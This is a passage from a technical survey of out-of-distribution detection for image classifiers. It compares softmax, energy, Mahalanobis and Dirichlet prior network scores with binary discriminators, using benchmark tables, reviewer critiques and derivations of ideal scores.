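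Much of the gap comes from not knowing which features matter. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose a small set of feature directions and computed Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. For four models, this raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so no single choice suited all three. Li and colleagues also added the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, which helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

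The upper bound is not strict, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible detector might do better with the same features. The linear classifier is also tested in the most favourable conditions for a discriminator, since its training and test outliers come from the same dataset. Part of its lead may therefore come from incidental cues that would not help with a new dataset.

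Li and colleagues make a strong case that low uncertainty does not guarantee a familiar input. The scores can still be useful, since uncertainty and unfamiliarity often go together in practice. Li and colleagues describe the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of classifier becomes more confident as inputs move away from its training data. These classifiers are networks built from ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

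Multiplying all of an input's values by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the largest logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and the probability of its class approaches one.

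Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" start equal, and then "cat" rises by 3 and "dog" by 1 for each unit of distance. The probability of "cat" is 88% after one unit, 98% after two and 99.995% after five. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only slows this rise.

Energy can fail in the same way. If the leading logit keeps rising, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more familiar. Mahalanobis distance is usually safer here, because features that grow without limit also move away from every class average. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance to the training points. In the latter, every logit approaches zero far from all the training points, so the classes become equally probable.

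Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about eight. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Most pixels in such images are at full brightness, so the images look nothing like the photographs a deployed system would normally receive. The experiment shows that a valid image can trigger the problem, but it does not measure how often real inputs would.

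The theorem also applies to a discriminator built from ReLUs. On inputs far from both of its training sources, the discriminator assigns nearly all probability to one of its two classes, which may be "familiar".

### Advantages of using the classifier itself

Because these scores need no training outliers, they can't be fitted to accidental differences between a familiar dataset and an outlier dataset. They also take little computation. Softmax probability, entropy and energy need only a few arithmetic operations on logits the classifier has already produced. Mahalanobis distance requires one pass through the training data to compute the averages and the covariance. All four can be added to a deployed classifier without changing its predictions.

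Some newer scores do need outliers to choose their settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores and tuned those with adjustable settings on a validation set that included OOD images. The basic forms of the four scores above have no such settings.

Another advantage is that softmax uncertainty relates directly to the classifier's decision. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, without any OOD data. In the cat-and-dog system, the photograph of the curled-up cat gets a low maximum probability, so a person can check it. A discriminator would probably accept the photograph because it shows a familiar animal, even if the classifier then calls the cat a dog.

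Krumpl and colleagues measured how much this worsens OOD detection. They separated the familiar images that a network classified correctly from those it got wrong, and tested how well three scores distinguished each group from OOD images. The table gives average AUROC in per cent over 56 networks. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an input's features to those of nearby training images. GRAM compares feature statistics at several layers with those of the training data.

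| Score | Correct vs incorrect predictions | Correctly classified vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The maximum softmax probability is the best of the three at finding the classifier's mistakes, but it often doesn't distinguish those mistakes from OOD images. GRAM is no better than guessing at finding mistakes, and its OOD detection doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. This supports Li and colleagues' distinction between doubt about the label and doubt about the source. Which kind of doubt matters more depends on the system. If engineers want to avoid acting on wrong labels, sending both misclassified and unfamiliar images to a person may be what they need.

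Covariate shift involves a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues point out that making a classifier's output insensitive to harmless changes, such as changes in lighting, also makes it a poor signal that those changes have occurred.

### Current benchmark results

Recent papers still report the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. The CIFAR figures below come from *AOE* (2026), which follows the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The ImageNet near-OOD figures cover one dataset, SSB-hard, and the far-OOD figures are averages over iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied photograph collection. For ResNet-50, the near-OOD figures come from *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and the far-OOD figures from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*. The figures for ConvNeXt V2-B, a more modern network, come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026).

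| Familiar data and classifier | Near AUROC (%) | Near FPR95 (%) | Far AUROC (%) | Far FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 48.2 | 90.7 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 77.8 | 58.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 85.2 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt V2-B | 82.1 | 62.0 | 92.2 | 28.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector reaches an AUROC of 88% but still accepts almost half of the near-OOD images, as measured by FPR95. The CIFAR-100 classifier does slightly worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images, so greater visual difference does not always make detection easier.

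ConvNeXt V2-B does better than ResNet-50 in every column, but its pretraining complicates the comparison. It was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. SSB-hard takes its images from the same collection, so the classifier has already learned about categories that the test treats as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues saw a sudden rise in AUROC among models with this pretraining on ImageNet-OOD, which also draws on ImageNet-21k.

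A different score can help, but the best one depends on the data. On the ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 89.5% for energy, four points higher than for softmax. Mahalanobis distance averages only 74.3%, although it reaches 89.8% on textures. For near OOD, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch* reports 77.4% for SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing the energy, and 72.1% for softmax.

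Mahalanobis distance does much better in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's validation images. Of the 21 scores tested, one from the Mahalanobis family came first or within 2.3 points of first for every classifier. But the benchmark is hard for all 21 scores, and the lowest FPR95 for any pairing of score and classifier was 64.4%.

### How training changes detection

Earlier studies mostly found that more accurate classifiers were better detectors, which would be convenient because accuracy is easy to measure, but they compared networks with different architectures. Krumpl and colleagues instead compared 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, that differed mainly in training method. Some were trained on distorted or blended images, for example, and others on images altered to fool the network. The OOD data ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and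 artificial images that imitate sensor failures.

Averaged over all 21 scores, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The decline is so small that accuracy above 76.2% is best treated as no guide to detection. The improvement below that point is also hard to interpret, because most of the less accurate networks were trained on images altered to fool them, and this training may itself affect detection. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across 54 models with varied architectures. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but on ImageNet-OOD the relationship became much weaker at around 75% accuracy.

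Krumpl and colleagues partly attribute the decline to methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which train a network on blends or patchworks of two images. These methods narrow the range of the largest logits and compress the features, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The decline is largest for scores that rely on the network's outputs or on particular patterns of activation.

The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of score and network explained another 21%, more than either the score or the network did alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks and were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. GRAM also ranked near the top and was more consistent. Engineers who use a modern training method therefore can't assume that the leading score on a standard benchmark will be the best for their network.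 The main experiment covers only one architecture, although Krumpl and colleagues report that its main findings held in a smaller check on vision transformers.

### Errors in the test data

A poor result can also come from the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents. The detector measured how a network's features changed when parts of the network were switched off, and compared these changes with those for the training documents. An AUROC so far below 50% meant that the detector usually rated the supposed outliers as more familiar than the in-distribution documents.

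It was right to do so, because the outliers were memos, one of the classes on which the network had trained. Memos were also among the documents that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC for detecting them rose to 91.1%. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the same documents rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

When this error occurs, a linear classifier given labelled examples can separate the leaked class almost perfectly, because the network has learned to recognise it, while detectors without such examples do badly. Balachandran tested this pattern as a sign of leaks in 52 settings, some with deliberate leaks. The test identified 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm among the 32 clean settings.

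An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs then flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Balachandran thinks the pair was flagged because the two datasets contain very similar photographs, which makes them hard to tell apart, and not because of a leak. The mistake in the document benchmark therefore does not explain the weak results on standard image benchmarks.

Those benchmarks can also be flawed because familiar objects appear in the OOD images. Balachandran cites a 2023 audit by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, which found that in some popular OOD datasets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet's classes. If a detector accepts such an image, the benchmark wrongly counts a mistake. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 OOD datasets reduced the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

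Correcting the document benchmark did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% using the same measurements as Balachandran's detector. No detector trained without OOD examples closed the gap.

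## A binary classifier and a Dirichlet prior network trained on the same outliers

In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trained a binary classifier and a Dirichlet prior network on the same familiar images and the same outliers, then tested both on other out-of-distribution datasets. Because both models trained on the same outliers, this is a fairer test than comparing a discriminator with an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the two performed almost equally well on most test sets, but with CIFAR-100 the prior network did much better.

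### From logits to a distribution over probabilities

A Dirichlet prior network outputs a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. The distribution can be narrow (for example, the probability of "cat" is almost certainly close to 55%) or wide (that probability could be anything).

Malinin and Gales compute this distribution from the usual logits. Class c has concentration parameter α_c = exp(z_c), and the sum of these parameters, α_0, is the precision. The average probability of class c is α_c/α_0, which equals the softmax probability, so the network chooses labels as an ordinary softmax classifier does. The precision controls the spread around that average. The table uses invented logits to show the intended behaviour for cats and dogs.

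| Input | Logits (cat, dog) | Concentration parameters | Precision | Average probability of "cat" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | (5, 0) | (148, 1) | 149 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Curled-up cat, face hidden | (5.2, 5) | (181, 148) | 330 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Aeroplane | (0.2, 0) | (1.2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The curled-up cat and the aeroplane have the same softmax probabilities but very different precisions. The energy score, which separated the same logits earlier, is minus the logarithm of the precision, so the two scores always rank inputs identically.

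With three classes, the possible sets of probabilities form a triangle with one class at each corner. A clear image should produce a narrow peak at a corner, an ambiguous image a narrow peak in the middle, and an OOD image a flat distribution over the whole triangle.

Ordinary training does not produce these shapes, because its loss ignores the overall level of the logits and so leaves the precision free to take any value. Malinin and Gales therefore use a loss with a separate target for each source:

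L = E_in[KL(sharp target ‖ output)] + E_out[KL(flat target ‖ output)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The flat target sets every concentration parameter to 1, which makes all sets of probabilities equally likely. The sharp target has a high precision, chosen in advance, and its average puts nearly all the probability on the correct class. Malinin and Gales left a little probability for the other classes because the loss was hard to optimise without it.

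Besides the precision, differential entropy and mutual information also measure the spread. Differential entropy is highest when the distribution is flat. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of predictions drawn from the distribution. For the curled-up cat, every draw is close to 55–45, so the two entropies are nearly equal and the mutual information is close to zero. For the aeroplane, some draws give "cat" a high probability and others "dog", so the mutual information is large.

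To test whether this separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as OOD data. The noise cut the AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy from 98.8% to 58.4%. The AUROC of the prior network's differential entropy fell only from 100% to 99.8%, but that of its mutual information fell to 22.3%, far worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are distinct, differential entropy beat the maximum softmax probability by less than half a point on each of three OOD datasets.

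### When ambiguous images also get flat distributions

In 2019 Malinin and Gales swapped the two arguments of the KL divergence, which made the network easier to train on many classes. Nandy and colleagues argue that this version can still confuse ambiguous images with OOD ones. The sharp target gives the correct class a large concentration parameter and every other class a value of 1. When an image could belong to several classes, the network splits the large value among them, which makes the distribution flatter.

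Nandy and colleagues give an example with three classes and two Dirichlet distributions, each with a precision of 102. The parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) describe a confident prediction, and (34, 34, 34) describe an ambiguous one. The second distribution has a higher differential entropy (−3.45 against −199.1) and about twelve times the mutual information. OOD images are also supposed to score high on both measures, so they conclude that ambiguous in-distribution images and OOD images can become indistinguishable.

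In the paper's published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer objected that the example does not come from optimising the loss. This can be checked because Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, later derived the ideal output for this loss on familiar data. The concentration parameter for class c is 1 + ν p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the true probability of the class and ν is the extra concentration in the target. Nandy and colleagues set the target for the correct class to 100, so ν is 99. An image that is equally likely to belong to any of three classes should get (34, 34, 34), as in their example, but a clear image should get (100, 1, 1).

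The table adds this clear image and two possible outputs for OOD images, with scores calculated from the standard formulas.

| Input | Concentration parameters | Precision | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in the example | (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) | 102 | −199.1 | 0.0008 |
| Clear, ideal under the loss | (100, 1, 1) | 102 | −7.3 | 0.0083 |
| Ambiguous | (34, 34, 34) | 102 | −3.5 | 0.0097 |
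| OOD, flat target | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −0.7 | 0.27 |
| OOD, all parameters below 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −13.0 | 0.84 |

Under the ideal output, the ambiguous image has only slightly higher mutual information than the clear one, while the flat target's is 27 times higher than the ambiguous image's. The precision is the same for both familiar images and far lower for the OOD image. The loss alone therefore does not make the outputs for ambiguous and OOD images similar.

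Trained networks fall short of this ideal. If precision responded only to unfamiliarity, it would be a poor predictor of which familiar images a network gets wrong. But in experiments by Nandy and colleagues, the precision of a prior network trained with the 2019 loss separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on CIFAR-100. These figures do not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because some misclassified images may also be unusual, which would justify a lower precision.

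### A loss that lowers precision on outliers

The remedy is to lower the concentration parameters for outliers below 1, as in the last row of the table. The distribution then has a peak at every corner of the triangle instead of being flat. This is an odd way to describe an aeroplane, because it means that the picture clearly shows one of the known classes and that each class is equally likely. But it gives the outlier a much lower precision than any familiar image should have.

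For a familiar image with label y and K possible classes, the new loss is

−log p_y − (λ_in/K) Σ_c sigmoid(z_c),

and for an outlier it is

−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c − (λ_out/K) Σ_c sigmoid(z_c).

The first terms are the Outlier Exposure loss, and the second terms control the precision. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 as the logit z increases. With λ_in at 0.5 and λ_out negative (−0.4 for ten classes and −0.49 for a hundred), training raises all the logits on familiar images and lowers them on outliers. Nandy and colleagues mention logits of about 5 and −5 as suitable values.

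The loss does not use the precision directly because precision grows exponentially with the logits, and in practice the training loss became undefined. Two reviewers questioned replacing it with a sigmoid, and one described the method as closer to Outlier Exposure with a constraint on the logits than to a Dirichlet model. The second terms also closely resemble the training of a binary classifier, since they reward high values on one source and low values on the other.

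Changing the shape of the output distribution reverses how differential entropy ranks inputs. Differential entropy was the best measure in the noisy-digit test, but it is very low for a distribution with sharp peaks at the corners. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the test outliers, differential entropy had an AUROC of 6%, compared with 99% for mutual information.

Nandy and colleagues tested whether the new loss separates misclassified images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones by fitting a Gaussian to two scores for each group and measuring the KL divergence between the groups. With TinyImageNet as the OOD set, replacing the 2019 loss with the new one raised the divergence from 1.8 to 44.5 for CIFAR-100, but only from 1.4 to 2.1 for CIFAR-10. A reviewer pointed out that the paper gives no rule for deciding which group an uncertain image belongs to.

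### The comparison with a binary classifier

In an appendix, Nandy and colleagues argue that if ambiguity between classes is the problem, the obvious solution is a binary classifier that detects outliers without having to tell those classes apart.

They argue against the binary classifier because it need not give an unknown OOD image a high probability of being an outlier. They illustrate this with two classifiers trained on the same pair of datasets. One treats CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and the other does the reverse. If the first gives a new image a high outlier probability, the second should give it a low one, although the image is unfamiliar in both cases.

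The experiment used these two settings. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, and the prior networks used the VGG-16 architecture. Nandy and colleagues trained each detector three times and tested it on five datasets not used in training: TinyImageNet, STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), LSUN and Places365 (both photographs of scenes), and Textures. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

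| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 familiar: binary | CIFAR-10 familiar: prior network | CIFAR-100 familiar: binary | CIFAR-100 familiar: prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.0 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| LSUN | 98.9 | 99.3 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Places365 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| Textures | 99.7 | 99.7 | 65.4 | 85.2 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the two detectors perform within half a point of each other except on STL-10, where the binary classifier is better by 8.4 points. With CIFAR-100, the prior network outperforms the binary classifier by 5 to 20 points on all five test sets.

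Nandy and colleagues write that the binary classifier "often" outperforms their network, but these figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The classifier wins one of the ten AUROC comparisons, ties two and loses seven. On their other measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, it wins two, ties two and loses six. The results better fit their more cautious statement that a binary classifier does not necessarily set an upper bound on detection.

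### Checking the result

For each test set, Nandy and colleagues reported the prior network's best result among several uncertainty measures, while the binary classifier had only one score. Their full results show that this apparent advantage made almost no difference. Mutual information alone gives the same figures in nine of the ten comparisons and lowers the tenth from 99.7% to 99.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, even the prior network's maximum softmax probability beats the binary classifier on every test set, although by only 1.6 points on LSUN.

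STL-10 is a poor test for the CIFAR-10 detectors. Nine of its ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so most of its "outliers" are cats, dogs, aeroplanes and other familiar objects from a different collection. The binary classifier's higher score on STL-10 means it is better at rejecting familiar objects photographed for another dataset. That helps a system that should reject any input that differs from its training data, but not one that should still recognise the aeroplane. A reviewer pointed out the overlap and argued that detecting such differences can mean the classifier is too sensitive to contrast or compression. On the other four test sets, the binary classifier averages 99.1% and the prior network 99.2%.

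The overlap causes a different problem in the CIFAR-100 setting, where CIFAR-10 supplies the training outliers. Most STL-10 images therefore belong to classes that both detectors saw as outliers in training. The prior network gets its best result on STL-10, and the binary classifier gets its second best.

The swap helps explain why the binary classifier does so much worse with CIFAR-100. In both settings, its task is to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Its near-perfect scores in the first setting show that textures and scenes look much less like CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own images do. These test images probably resemble CIFAR-100 more, because it includes plants, people and landscapes, whereas CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. That resemblance pushes the classifier towards "outlier" in the first setting and "familiar" in the second. Nandy and colleagues predicted this reversal,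 although it is incomplete, since every AUROC stays above 50%.

The second setting has less varied outliers (ten classes instead of a hundred) and more varied familiar data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Neither setting follows the usual advice to use a large and varied set of outliers. However, a reviewer noted that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection of small images. The binary classifier therefore had fewer incidental cues to exploit than it would have with two unrelated datasets.

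Nandy and colleagues also trained other detectors on the same outliers, and these help show why the prior network did better. The table compares four detectors with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, using entropy for Outlier Exposure and mutual information for both prior networks.

| Test outliers | Binary | Outlier Exposure | Prior network, 2019 loss | Prior network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
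| TinyImageNet | 84.8 | 91.2 | 83.8 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 96.8 |
| LSUN | 91.2 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 96.5 |
| Places365 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 94.5 |
| Textures | 65.4 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 93.5 |

The prior network with the 2019 loss performs worse than the binary classifier on every test set except Textures, so a Dirichlet output is not enough to outperform a discriminator. Outlier Exposure, which has no Dirichlet output, outperforms the binary classifier on all five test sets. Its overall lead is almost 6 points, compared with 9.4 for the new prior network. One likely reason is that a network trained on class labels learns features that the binary task does not require.

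The remaining 3.6 points depend on the score. With entropy instead of mutual information, the new prior network averages 89.9%, the same as Outlier Exposure. The gain therefore comes from the overall level of the logits, which the sigmoid terms train to separate familiar images from outliers directly, as a discriminator does. A reviewer asked whether the precision could also serve as a score for Outlier Exposure. It can, since any softmax classifier has logits, but the paper does not report the result. Some of the gain might therefore be available without the new loss.

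### Does the objection apply only to binary classifiers?

Nandy and colleagues conclude that a binary classifier may be unsuitable because nobody knows in advance what the OOD test images will be like. A NeurIPS reviewer called this a valid criticism but said it also applies to Nandy and colleagues' method, which learns from outliers too. The reviewer cited work on detecting faults in machines, where binary classifiers trained on outliers had been very effective.

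The reply seems right. Nandy and colleagues say they explicitly train their network to give low precision to any unknown image that does not fit the known classes, but the only such images in training are the chosen outliers, and no term in the loss covers the rest. The network's high scores on CIFAR-100 show that low precision carried over to five other datasets. That is useful evidence, but the binary classifier's scores are evidence of the same kind.

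The detectors did differ in consistency. With CIFAR-100, the binary classifier's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points across the three runs, compared with about 0.1 for the new prior network. This fits the claim that training leaves the binary classifier's output on unknown images less constrained. However, Outlier Exposure also varied by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and three runs give only a rough estimate.

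### Later criticism of Dirichlet-based uncertainty

Since 2020, researchers have mostly asked whether a Dirichlet network's uncertainty means what its designers intended. Much of this work concerns evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018. An evidential network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it usually trains without outliers and uses a penalty to keep the distribution from becoming too sharp. Several critics place prior networks in the same family.

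Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared this uncertainty with a measurable standard. If a classifier's prediction is uncertain because its training set is limited, then retraining it on a fresh training set of the same size should change the prediction. The more the prediction changes, the wider the distribution ought to be. In a simulated problem with one input and two classes, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 such training sets. The evidential networks' distributions did not match the variation between these networks. Without a penalty, one common type of evidential network produced a distribution that was almost a single point. When a penalty was added, the width depended on the strength the researchers chose for it.

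The simulation did not include networks trained on outliers, so it applies to prior networks only indirectly. Jürgens and colleagues also explain why the mismatch need not harm OOD detection, which requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. They think this is probably why evidential methods do well at it.

Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their formula for the ideal output. The concentration parameters for a familiar image add up to K + ν, where ν is a setting the researcher chooses, so more training data does not change the sum. In their experiments, accuracy rose with the size of the training set while mutual information stayed almost constant, although uncertainty due to limited data should have shrunk. They therefore describe these networks as energy-based OOD detectors with a Dirichlet distribution added for mathematical convenience.

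This criticism is more damaging to evidential networks that claim to measure all epistemic uncertainty than to Malinin and Gales's method, which treats distributional uncertainty as separate from model uncertainty. But Malinin and Gales also replace the distribution over network weights with a single estimate. A reviewer complained in 2018 that this removed most of the paper's Bayesian structure, leaving a softmax over an ordinary network.

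Extending the calculation to the outliers shows what an ideal prior network's precision measures. For the 2019 loss, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the precision at an input x is

α_0(x) = K + ν p(x|in) / [p(x|in) + γ p(x|out)],

where γ is the weight of the outlier term. The fraction is the ideal output of a discriminator trained with γ outliers per familiar image. With γ at 1, an input that gets 0.75 from the discriminator gets a precision of 10 + 99 × 0.75, or about 84, from a ten-class prior network with ν at 99. Both detectors always rank inputs in the same order.

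In this ideal case, the prior network's precision holds no information about unfamiliarity beyond what a discriminator learns from the same outliers. The gaps in the experiments must come from limited data, imperfect training and the other losses and scores. Under this formula, the prior network also has no protection where training outliers are absent, because its ideal precision there depends on the same density ratio as the discriminator's output.

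*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, likewise states that how well a prior network works depends on how well its training outliers represent the OOD data it later receives. One of the 2018 reviewers had pointed out that this depends heavily on the application. For a speech recogniser, OOD data might mean another language, unknown words or unfamiliar noise.

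Training without outliers avoids this dependence, but detection may be worse. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends the original evidential method by arguing that its penalty is designed to promote high uncertainty away from the training data. But the evidential network that Nandy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 76% AUROC across the five test sets with its best measure, compared with 84% for the binary classifier.

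Posterior networks, another alternative, fit a density model to the classifier's internal features and lower the precision where the density is low. The 2026 survey lists as an advantage that they need no outliers. However, when Shen and colleagues compared six Dirichlet methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found no clear benefit from either the density model or training outliers. They also reported that the results of outlier training were sensitive to the architecture, and that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features. Their finding on outliers conflicts with the large gains Nandy and colleagues measured. The two studies used mostly different test sets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

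The Dirichlet distribution is also restrictive. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that it can rarely describe how the predictions of real networks vary. Its average and precision determine everything else, so it cannot, for example, distinguish doubt mainly between two particular classes from another pattern of doubt with the same average. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to users' clicks on ranked results, still uses the method but accepts that training does not lead to a correct distribution and treats the output as a useful approximation.

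To restore the missing model uncertainty, Shen and colleagues train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This uncertainty does shrink as the training set grows, and the method was among the best in their OOD tests, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. It needs no outliers, but it requires training all the other networks first.

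## Combining a discriminator with a classifier

An ideal prior network ranks inputs exactly as an ideal discriminator trained on the same outliers does. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived similar results for three more common ways of training a classifier on outliers: Outlier Exposure, a background class and energy fine-tuning. In each case the ideal score depends only on p(in|x), the discriminator's ideal output, and the top class probability c(x). The latter is the highest probability that an ideal classifier gives to any class, assuming that x is familiar. The methods differ in how they combine the two quantities and in how well a real network learns them.

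### The training objectives

Outlier Exposure adds a term for the outliers to the ordinary classification loss. If there are K classes and the classifier gives class k the probability q_k, the full loss is

E_in[−log q_y] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log q_k].

E_in and E_out are averages over familiar images and outliers, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers they had already trained and trained them with this loss for ten more passes through the data, with λ at 0.5. FPR95, which they define by false alarms on familiar images, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on TinyImageNet. The test outliers came from datasets they had not used in training.

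A background class needs no new loss, only the label K+1 for every outlier. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) reports that this often outperforms more complicated methods when the outliers are real images or text, although several earlier studies had found it ineffective. The paper also notes that the method adds no loss settings to tune.

Energy fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues proposed along with the energy score, sets the overall level of the logits that ordinary training leaves free. It adds two penalties to the classification loss:

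E_in[max(0, energy(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − energy(x))²].

The margin m_in is lower than m_out. The loss penalizes a familiar image only if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out.

### Three ideal scores

For Outlier Exposure, take one input x and set λ to the number of outliers per familiar image, as before. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss at x is

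−Σ_k [p(in|x) p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K] log q_k.

The terms in square brackets sum to 1 across the classes, so the loss is lowest when each q_k equals its bracketed term. The ideal output is therefore a weighted average of the true class probabilities, with weight p(in|x), and equal probabilities, with weight 1 − p(in|x). Suppose a picture has a 60% chance of being familiar and, if it is familiar, a 90% chance of being a cat. The ideal cat-or-dog classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

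With a background class, the same picture gets 0.54 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.40 for the background. This output gives two possible scores: one minus the background probability, which is p(in|x), and the largest probability among the known classes, which is p(in|x) c(x).

For energy fine-tuning, the ideal energy is a weighted average of the margins, p(in|x) m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) m_out. With margins of −20 and −5, the picture gets an energy of −14. An ideal network can reach this energy without classifying any worse, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

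All of these methods therefore use one of three scores:

- s1 = p(in|x), from a discriminator, a background class or energy fine-tuning.
- s2 = p(in|x) c(x), from the known classes of a classifier with a background class, or from multiplying a discriminator's output by a classifier's confidence.
- s3 = p(in|x) (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K, from Outlier Exposure.

They don't always rank inputs in the same order. The table gives four invented inputs to a classifier with ten classes.

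| Input | Probability of being familiar | Top class probability | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

B is more likely than A to be familiar, so B scores higher on s1. But B's label is uncertain, so A scores well above B on both s2 and s3. D scores slightly higher than C on s2, but C scores higher on s3, even though C has an even chance of being an outlier and D is certainly familiar.

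The score s3 exceeds s2 by (1 − p(in|x))/K, which grows as the input looks more like an outlier. This difference can't exceed 0.1 with ten classes or 0.01 with a hundred, so the two scores usually agree closely.

The scores s2 and s3 differ most on ambiguous familiar inputs. With s3, the common side of the euro coin and the poker chip both score 1/K, but with s2 the chip scores zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when little is known about the application, but they leave open whether s3 is fundamentally better in other situations.

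### Which score is best depends on the errors that matter

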